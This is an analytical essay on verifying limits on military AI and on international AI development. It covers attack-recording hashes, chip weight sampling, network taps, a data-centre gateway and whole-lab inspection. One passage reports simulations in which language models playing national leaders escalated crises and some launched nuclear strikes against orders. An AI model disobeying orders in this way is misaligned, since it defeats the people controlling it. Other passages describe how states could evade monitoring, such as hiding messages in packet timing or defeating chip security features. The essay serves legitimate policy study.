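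The pattern is persuasive, but the evidence is limited. Only five of the 24 technologies are in the dead zone, and one of those is motor vehicles, which few governments can ever have wanted to limit. The researchers also knew how the talks had ended when they rated each technology, although they published their rating rules. They do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that governments will sometimes sign an agreement they cannot check, so the theory is better at predicting whether an agreement will have inspectors than whether governments will reach an agreement at all.

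States can also make a technology easier to distinguish. The 1979 SALT II treaty required some bombers carrying cruise missiles to be visibly different from similar aircraft without them, so that each side could count them separately by satellite.

### Drones, targeting software and large models

Military AI includes several technologies that differ on both measures. Armed drones are the easiest to limit. A satellite can recognise a large drone such as the MQ-9 on a runway, and hardly any civilian company has a use for one. Gerans also look like weapons, but each fits in a box, so Boria would have to enter Arden's factories to count them. A small quadcopter carrying a grenade is the same machine that a farmer uses to inspect a field. Arden and Boria could therefore agree to cap the number of large drones, but a cap on quadcopters would be almost impossible to check. The study's category of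 "drones" is too broad to show this difference.

Targeting software belongs in the dead zone. A program that finds trucks in a video can count traffic or choose targets on the same small computers. An inspector who read Arden's version would learn which vehicles it recognised and how to disguise them, so Arden would have a strong reason to refuse inspection. Such software matters even when it is not built into a weapon. Antena 3 reports that American forces, who used AI to help choose what to strike, hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran.

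Large AI models are the hardest to classify by use, because the same model can draft letters and plan air strikes. They are already spreading through offices and headquarters, so integration is high as well. But training one takes many chips, which an inspector could count. Vaynman and Volpe left semiconductors and powerful computers out of their data because these are not weapons and nobody had seriously considered an agreement to limit them. They noted that both would also have been widely used and hard to classify as military or civilian. A limit on training might still be possible, but it would not show what an army did with the finished model.

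### A setting that can change after inspection

Another problem with an agreement on autonomy is that the same weapon may be legal one day and illegal the next. Suppose Arden's drone finds a vehicle, sends a picture to an operator and waits for permission to attack. The instruction to wait may be a single line of software. Even if an inspector confirms that the line is there, Arden can remove it from 5,000 drones that night.

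A weapon's software can be changed in minutes, so no schedule of inspections could be frequent enough to rule out a change between visits. Nuclear inspectors have more time, because a state would need at least a week to turn plutonium metal into bomb components. Inspectors could record a fingerprint of the approved software and compare it later, but armies at war constantly change their software to deal with jamming, and each change would require a new check.

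An inspector learns little more from the hardware. The camera and processor a drone needs to navigate without satellite signals can also be used to choose a target. A radio shows only that an operator could have taken part. Commanders also have a strong reason to change the setting during a war, because a drone that must wait for permission becomes useless when an enemy jams its radio.

### Proving that a person ordered the attack

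In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking each attack instead of each weapon. A state would record what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and when. It would keep the recording secret but give an international organisation a hash of it, a short code calculated from the file. Nobody can reconstruct the recording from the hash, but changing a single frame would change the hash. If someone later questioned the attack, the state would show the recording to investigators, who would recalculate the hash and compare it with the one the organisation held.

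This avoids much of the usual conflict between inspection and secrecy, because the state reveals only the recordings investigators request. It also stops Arden from inventing an operator after a complaint. If Boria reports an attack at 14:32 and Arden filed no hash for that time, Arden has to explain why.

Investigators could also choose recordings at random. Suppose Arden files hashes for 2,000 attacks, of which 20 had no human operator, and investigators ask to see 100. The formula for checking a storeroom gives them a 64 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 20. They would still have to recognise that it had no operator, which is the weakest point of the scheme. A program can press a button as easily as a person can, and Arden could hash a false recording right after the attack. A tamper-proof recorder would make faking harder, but both sides would have to trust the recorder,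 as with the information barriers for warheads.

Even a genuine recording does not show that the operator thought about the decision. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a target by a program called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed this account of how it used the program. A record of such an approval would satisfy a treaty that required a human decision, unless the treaty also specified how much the operator had to know and how long the decision should take.

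Some attacks would leave no complete recording. When a drone loses its radio link, the control station has a record only of the last order it sent, and a one-way attack drone destroys its memory on impact. A treaty could require drones to abandon the attack when the link fails. The rule would be clear, but it would remove the main military advantage of autonomy, and the states that objected in Geneva would be unlikely to accept it.

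### What a captured weapon could prove

Some drones crash without exploding, and the side that recovers them could look for evidence of a violation. Investigators can usually identify the type of weapon from a wreck, but not how its owner used it. In March 2021 a UN panel investigating breaches of the arms embargo on Libya described attacks by the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that could work without a link to an operator. The panel's photograph of a wrecked Kargu-2 was good evidence that someone had broken the embargo, but it could not show whether the drone had chosen a target by itself. The manufacturer said that an operator had to make that decision.

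The Russian V2U is a better case because some recovered examples had no radio, which is stronger evidence of autonomy than any software setting. But an operator might have chosen a particular target before launch and loaded its picture. To rule that out, investigators would need the drone's memory, which could show what it had been looking for and whether it changed its target during the flight. Anti-tamper measures might have erased that evidence. A treaty could forbid erasing such records, but armed forces would object that the enemy could then study the rest of the software.

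The state that captures a weapon is usually the one making the accusation, and it has had time to alter the evidence. Digital signatures could partly solve this problem. Many manufacturers sign their software with a secret key, and devices can be set to run only programs with a valid signature. If Boria captured a drone and showed that it contained an autonomous targeting program signed by Arden, Arden could not plausibly claim that Boria had written it. Arden could avoid this by leaving the program unsigned, unless a treaty made unsigned programs a violation.

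Captured weapons could still be a useful deterrent in a long war. If Arden launches 500 illegal drones and 1 per cent come down with readable memories, the chance that Boria recovers at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

If only one in a thousand survives in that condition, the chance falls to about 39 per cent. Either way, the evidence is available only after the attacks have begun, because a state's weapons cannot be captured this way until it has used them.

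### Whether AI researchers should design the checks

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that diplomats cannot solve these problems without technical help. They point out that earlier inspectors relied on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors could tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s by the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows what an AI model will do. Researchers can examine parts of a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet give conclusive answers that other experts would accept.

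Fujimoto and Benz propose research on several kinds of checks. Governments would first need to define the abilities they wanted to prohibit and agree which code, weights, data and logs an inspector could see. Researchers could then develop safeguards that are hard to remove and ways to monitor the computing power that armed forces use for AI. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems than in civilian ones, and that a limit on military systems alone would do less damage to other research, but they present this as a hypothesis to test.

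The hypothesis looks doubtful for autonomous weapons, because the V2U reportedly finds its targets with a small, freely available program. It may hold for systems that plan whole campaigns. But an army could train such a system in a civilian data centre, so inspectors would have to check civilian centres as well as military ones.

Some of the warnings also go further than the evidence. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that no agreement could be enforced if governments used language models in military applications. They cite simulations in which such models played national leaders. In one, all five models tended to escalate the conflict, and in another with twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. The experiments are a good reason to keep language models away from launch decisions, but they used invented crises and models that have since been superseded. A state would also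 remain responsible for what its software did, as it is for what its soldiers do.

Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that their premise may be wrong. Critics of arms control say that transparency exposes weaknesses, that agreements can upset a balance of power that was preventing war, and that they do nothing about the conflicts of interest behind an arms race. The failure to verify the Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent, because biology and AI both have many private developers, widely available tools and mostly peaceful uses. Software is also harder to observe than a laboratory and changes faster. Fujimoto and Benz reply that these obstacles make the work more urgent. They recommend developing AI cautiously and continuing to talk in the meantime, and they mention confidence-building measures, in which countries explain what they are doing without accepting limits.

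They also cite the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons privately. Many leading AI researchers work for companies with defence contracts, so they are less independent than that comparison suggests. A better method of verification would not have persuaded Russia to accept the word "negotiate". It might matter more to governments such as Britain and France, which already say they want humans to remain in control but have not agreed to make that a legal obligation.

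## Proposals for verifying limits on AI development, 2023–2026

Since 2023, researchers have looked for ways to verify limits on AI by checking the hardware it uses, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a model.

A cap on total computing power would be the simplest limit to check. Arden would declare its advanced chips, and inspectors would have to establish that it had no others, but they would not learn what the chips were doing. To check a limit on the size of training runs, they would have to establish that no group of chips, possibly in several buildings, had together performed more than the permitted number of operations on one model. A ban on a dangerous use, such as planning cyberattacks, would be even harder to check, because Arden could break it on any chips that can run a copy of the model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University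 of Oxford report, lists the difficulty of proving that something did not happen as one of the main obstacles to verification.

Many proposals focus on training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the scale of training, but let people keep using existing applications. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the measures in eight such proposals and counts as many as a hundred in a single source.

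### Shavit's weight samples

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) set out a scheme that many later proposals build on. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide its weights among many chips, which update their shares throughout training. Under the scheme, software built into each chip would copy the weights it held at random moments and record a hash of them, the kind of short code that Gubrud and Altmann had proposed for recordings of attacks. The timing would be random so that a cheating developer could not predict when to swap in harmless weights. The developer would also keep a transcript of the training, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

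Inspectors would choose chips at random, check each one's serial number and its hashes of model weights, and look for signs of tampering. For every hash, the developer would have to produce a transcript of the training that led to those weights. Different training is extremely unlikely to produce the same millions of numbers, so a false transcript should fail when inspectors repeat parts of the training. They could do this on computers that both governments trusted, without seeing the model themselves.

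Suppose 1 per cent of Arden's chips hold evidence of an undeclared run. The chance that *n* random checks find at least one of them is about

1 − 0.99ⁿ

and 299 checks bring it to 95 per cent. As long as the stock is large, its size hardly matters, so 299 checks would do for a hundred thousand chips or ten million. But if only one chip in a thousand holds evidence, inspectors need almost 3,000. A chip may also have worked on the run without saving anything. Shavit assumed that each chip would copy its weights about once every ten days. After 30 days on the run, a chip would have a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one copy, but after five days only 39 per cent.

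Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA had in 2021, would have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within a month of its completion. This assumed that there were ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and that each inspector could check a thousand chips a year. Smaller runs are harder to catch because they use fewer chips and leave less evidence. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to check about 770 chips a year to catch a run of 10²⁵ operations, but 24,300 to catch one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

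The scheme has large gaps, most of which Shavit acknowledged. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt until inspectors can reliably recognise such work. The scheme also could not recall a model once someone had copied its weights.

The built-in software is another weak point. Shavit cited as a precedent similar software that Nvidia used to slow cryptocurrency mining on some gaming chips. Nvidia introduced it in 2021 and within weeks accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one chip. Miners defeated the remaining limits the following year. Inspectors of AI chips could look for physical tampering, which Nvidia could not do in its customers' homes, but they would face governments rather than hobbyists.

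### Six layers of evidence

In a July 2025 report covering work that occupies thousands of chips for months, Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. Each layer could in principle detect every sort of violation, from a false declaration to a hidden data centre.

Security features inside an AI chip would give the most direct view of its work. A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, which could record that work and sign the record with a secret key. A stricter version would disable any chip that did not regularly receive a licence, so a hidden data centre would soon be useless. Many chips already have some of these features, but attackers keep defeating them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers can rarely fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million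 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps record a sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Analysts would compare the sample with what the declared work should have produced. To hide secret work, Arden could encrypt the traffic or keep the work within a group of chips that no tap reached. Engineers could fit some taps to existing data centres, but recording everything that passes between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced parts.

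Sensors could measure a data centre's electricity use, heat or radio emissions. Inspectors would rerun random pieces of the declared work on trusted computers to learn how much time and power it should have taken, and an excess would suggest a hidden job. Arden could disguise the excess by declaring work it never did or by running its declared programs inefficiently. The sensors can be simple, but working out from their readings what a chip was doing is an unsolved problem, and the answer would always have a margin of error.

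Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Governments could let employees see some of their employer's declarations, meet inspectors regularly in private and receive rewards for reporting violations. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model. If each of them independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one did so. A government could reduce that chance to 26 per cent or less by using only 30 people, choosing them for loyalty and watching them closely. AI that replaces engineers would make it easier to keep the team small.

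Interviews could catch employees who meant to reveal nothing, if their accounts contradicted one another. They are also possible now, though nobody knows how well a rehearsed team could lie. The two governments would have to agree on a narrow set of questions to keep inspectors from using the interviews to collect trade secrets.

The last layer is national intelligence, including informants, intercepted messages and hacking. A state can use it without the other state's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations this way. But a competent security service can thwart it, and a third country may not believe an accusation if it cannot see the source.

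Baker and colleagues want several layers of verification because they fail for different reasons. If an engineer disables a chip's records, a power meter still measures the electricity it uses, and the colleagues he needs may talk. Three independent methods that each had a 50 per cent chance of catching Arden would together have an 87.5 per cent chance. In practice they would not be fully independent, since one security service might control the engineers, the buildings and the witnesses. The methods must also cover the same violations. Taps and sensors in Arden's known data centres would not detect a model being trained elsewhere.

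### Access in place of new technology

A government that wanted an agreement soon could not wait for the more technical layers of verification. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that most of the methods they examined would need years of research. They argued that physical access could often substitute for the missing technology. For example, inspectors could locate chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none left, without waiting for chips that can securely report their own position. Baker and colleagues treat cameras and inspections as supplements, and rely more on evidence that requires less trust in what inspectors happen to see.

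Inspectors with access to the building could also limit the connections between chips, which wouldn't require reading any code. Chips training one model must repeatedly exchange updates to its weights, while a chip used to answer questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. If the slow connection carried a megabyte a second, it could deliver text to several thousand users at once, but sending a single full update of a one-terabyte model would take more than eleven days. Developers have learned to compress updates and exchange them less often, so the limit would need regular revision.

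This approach saves engineering time, but its weakness is that it requires more political trust, because a government has to let foreigners into its data centres. The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan's inspectors in 1946, when it had far less valuable commercial secrets to protect.

### Looking for hidden data centres

A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips uses roughly 150 megawatts, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and power lines. A data centre with 5,000 uses about as much electricity as a modest factory and could be mistaken for one. Because developers can increasingly train one model across several sites, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the few factories that make them, and searching for buildings as a second check. Baker and colleagues would add cameras, records from suppliers of other specialised equipment, and the IAEA's practice of checking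 a finished building against its plans.

Tracking would work best for chips not yet made. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled to China is so uncertain that an American inspector could not tell whether a Chinese declaration was complete to within a million H100-equivalents. Even 290,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of the estimate, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten days at 40 per cent of top speed. Chinese officials could offer to declare the smuggled chips in exchange for an amnesty, but inspectors would have only sales records and intelligence to check the declaration against.

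### Chips that a rival made

An American inspector could not rely on the security features of a Huawei chip, and China has already questioned those of Nvidia's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes to avoid this problem with a gateway through which all data entering or leaving a data centre must pass.

The gateway would hash everything that passed through it and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while Arden kept the original data. Later the inspectors would pick hashes at random, and Arden would have to submit the matching data to a sealed computing centre, where both sides could check whether the declared model had produced it. If Arden had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 of these checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing it.

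Each side would have a safeguard against cheating by the other. Arden would worry that the gateway was sending Arden's secrets along with the hashes, so a passive glass splitter with no processor would give Arden a copy of the light on the inspectors' cable. The inspectors would worry that Arden was hiding messages in the timing of the data or in the arbitrary numbers that internet equipment attaches to every packet, so the gateway would retime the packets and replace those numbers with ones the two sides had generated together, so that neither could choose them.

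The gateway is a clever but narrow answer to mutual distrust. It would stop Arden from sending a forbidden model out over the cables, but not from training one. Guards would have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a disk. The gateway would not cover hidden data centres, and it is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

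### A limit that wears out

More efficient training would weaken any of these arrangements. Suppose inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the work of Arden's 100,000 H100s. The rest is the work of 5,000 chips, which at 40 per cent of top speed would need about 19 months to complete 10²⁶ operations. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, as it had been doing by 2024, two years later those 5,000 chips could train an equally capable model in about ten weeks. The agreement could lower the limit eightfold to match, but by Shavit's method that would raise the number of inspectors needed from 232 to roughly 1,900.

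*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower. The follower advances partly by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. But both countries keep acquiring chips. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed work could reach the frozen frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. The agreement can hold until the burden of the monitoring needed to deter this exceeds what either country gains from cooperating. In one example, that point comes after 18.9 months. The figure depends on invented inputs, but the same reasoning applies to any pause that doesn't limit chip production.

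Baker and colleagues accept that nobody could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely. They propose using the time it provides to study the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production or research that makes training cheaper. Restricting research would be very intrusive, because an algorithm can begin as a few lines in a notebook, which inspectors could not detect by counting chips.

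### Prototypes and tests by December 2026

Researchers have tested some parts of these proposals. A training run usually can't be repeated exactly, because small rounding differences between chips accumulate. In 2023 Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud found that a language model fits data it has just seen slightly better than other data, and used this to expose several kinds of false training transcript, though only for small models. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues addressed the same problem for models that answer questions. By rerunning the declared model with the same random choices, they could tell almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output whether someone had substituted a compressed version.

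The UK AI Security Institute has also run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. They ran a safety test without exposing the model or the questions, using chips with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a program that all parties have approved. Baker and colleagues, who describe the pilot, expect that determined attackers could break the current chips.

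Two companies are now assembling such parts into larger systems. Amodo Design, a British engineering firm, is combining network taps with Karvonen's method on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its August 2026 post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Its partner in the post, the start-up Lucid Computing, is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each. The equipment has to support three claims, including one about where the computing takes place, according to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. A government-funded team will attack the system without showing Lucid its plans, and will publish the results even if the equipment fails. This is the right kind of test, but both companies were describing unfinished work, and Lucid's sixteen chips are far fewer than the hundred thousand that a large cluster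 can contain.

The field is still small. A workshop in May 2026 on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew just over a hundred researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Chinese and Western researchers now collaborate on some of the work. In one joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend developing verification technology through research that both countries trust, and say that the existing methods vary in maturity.

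### Whether a crude system would be enough

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments could start without any of this equipment. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would question staff, examine the hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of every job run on the chips. Most of the companies already log this information for their own use. Choussat and Khoja think the inspectors could enforce even detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI systems may do research unsupervised, and that the inspections could provide years in which to develop better methods.

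The proposal's main strength is that an inspector can find out what an experiment is for by reading a team's messages. The technical schemes are weakest at this, since a power meter can't measure an experiment's purpose. It would also be hard to run a big project in a company full of inspectors without leaving some trace.

Choussat and Khoja's proposal does less to protect secrets. They compare their inspectors with the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases, but those warheads stayed under covers and the inspectors never saw a design. A Chinese inspector reading an American company's code would see how to make the product. Choussat and Khoja reply that spies can steal most of this anyway. That may be true of documents, but inspectors who spent months beside working engineers would also pick up tacit knowledge, which spies seldom get. In Gan's terms, the follower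 would learn faster from the leader during the pause.

Military AI work is harder to verify. A government could open its companies to inspectors while a separate team trained a forbidden model at an army base. Choussat and Khoja would look for such a project through chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use, though the size of existing chip stocks would remain uncertain. If inspectors asked to enter the base, its commander would have the same reason to refuse as Iraq or Iran had. An agreement that exempted military sites would leave out the projects that each government feared most.

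Other researchers doubt that the technical alternative is close. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several plans for international institutions and finds that all of them depend on tools that do not yet exist in a usable form, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof that training followed the rules. More generally, Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts that governments will refuse intrusive inspection of a technology with so many uses. Governments therefore have no checks ready to introduce that would adequately protect their secrets. A limited agreement is still possible, for example to declare the largest civilian data centres and let inspectors count the chips there, but it would offer little protection against a determined cheat.

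Political will is also scarce. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support developing tools for pacing AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Governments have been discussing much smaller steps. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that the US-China channel for warning of AI incidents was not yet working, and that officials planned to discuss sharing methods for testing advanced systems.

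Some of the people who design these systems also worry that they could do harm. If chips needed a licence to keep running, whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's data centres in a dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown, and they advise against developing better lie detectors for interviews because governments could use them on anyone. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that its methods could be used to do harm and that publishing them could help evaders. Shavit limited his scheme to data-centre chips because he considered it unacceptable to police what people do on their own computers.
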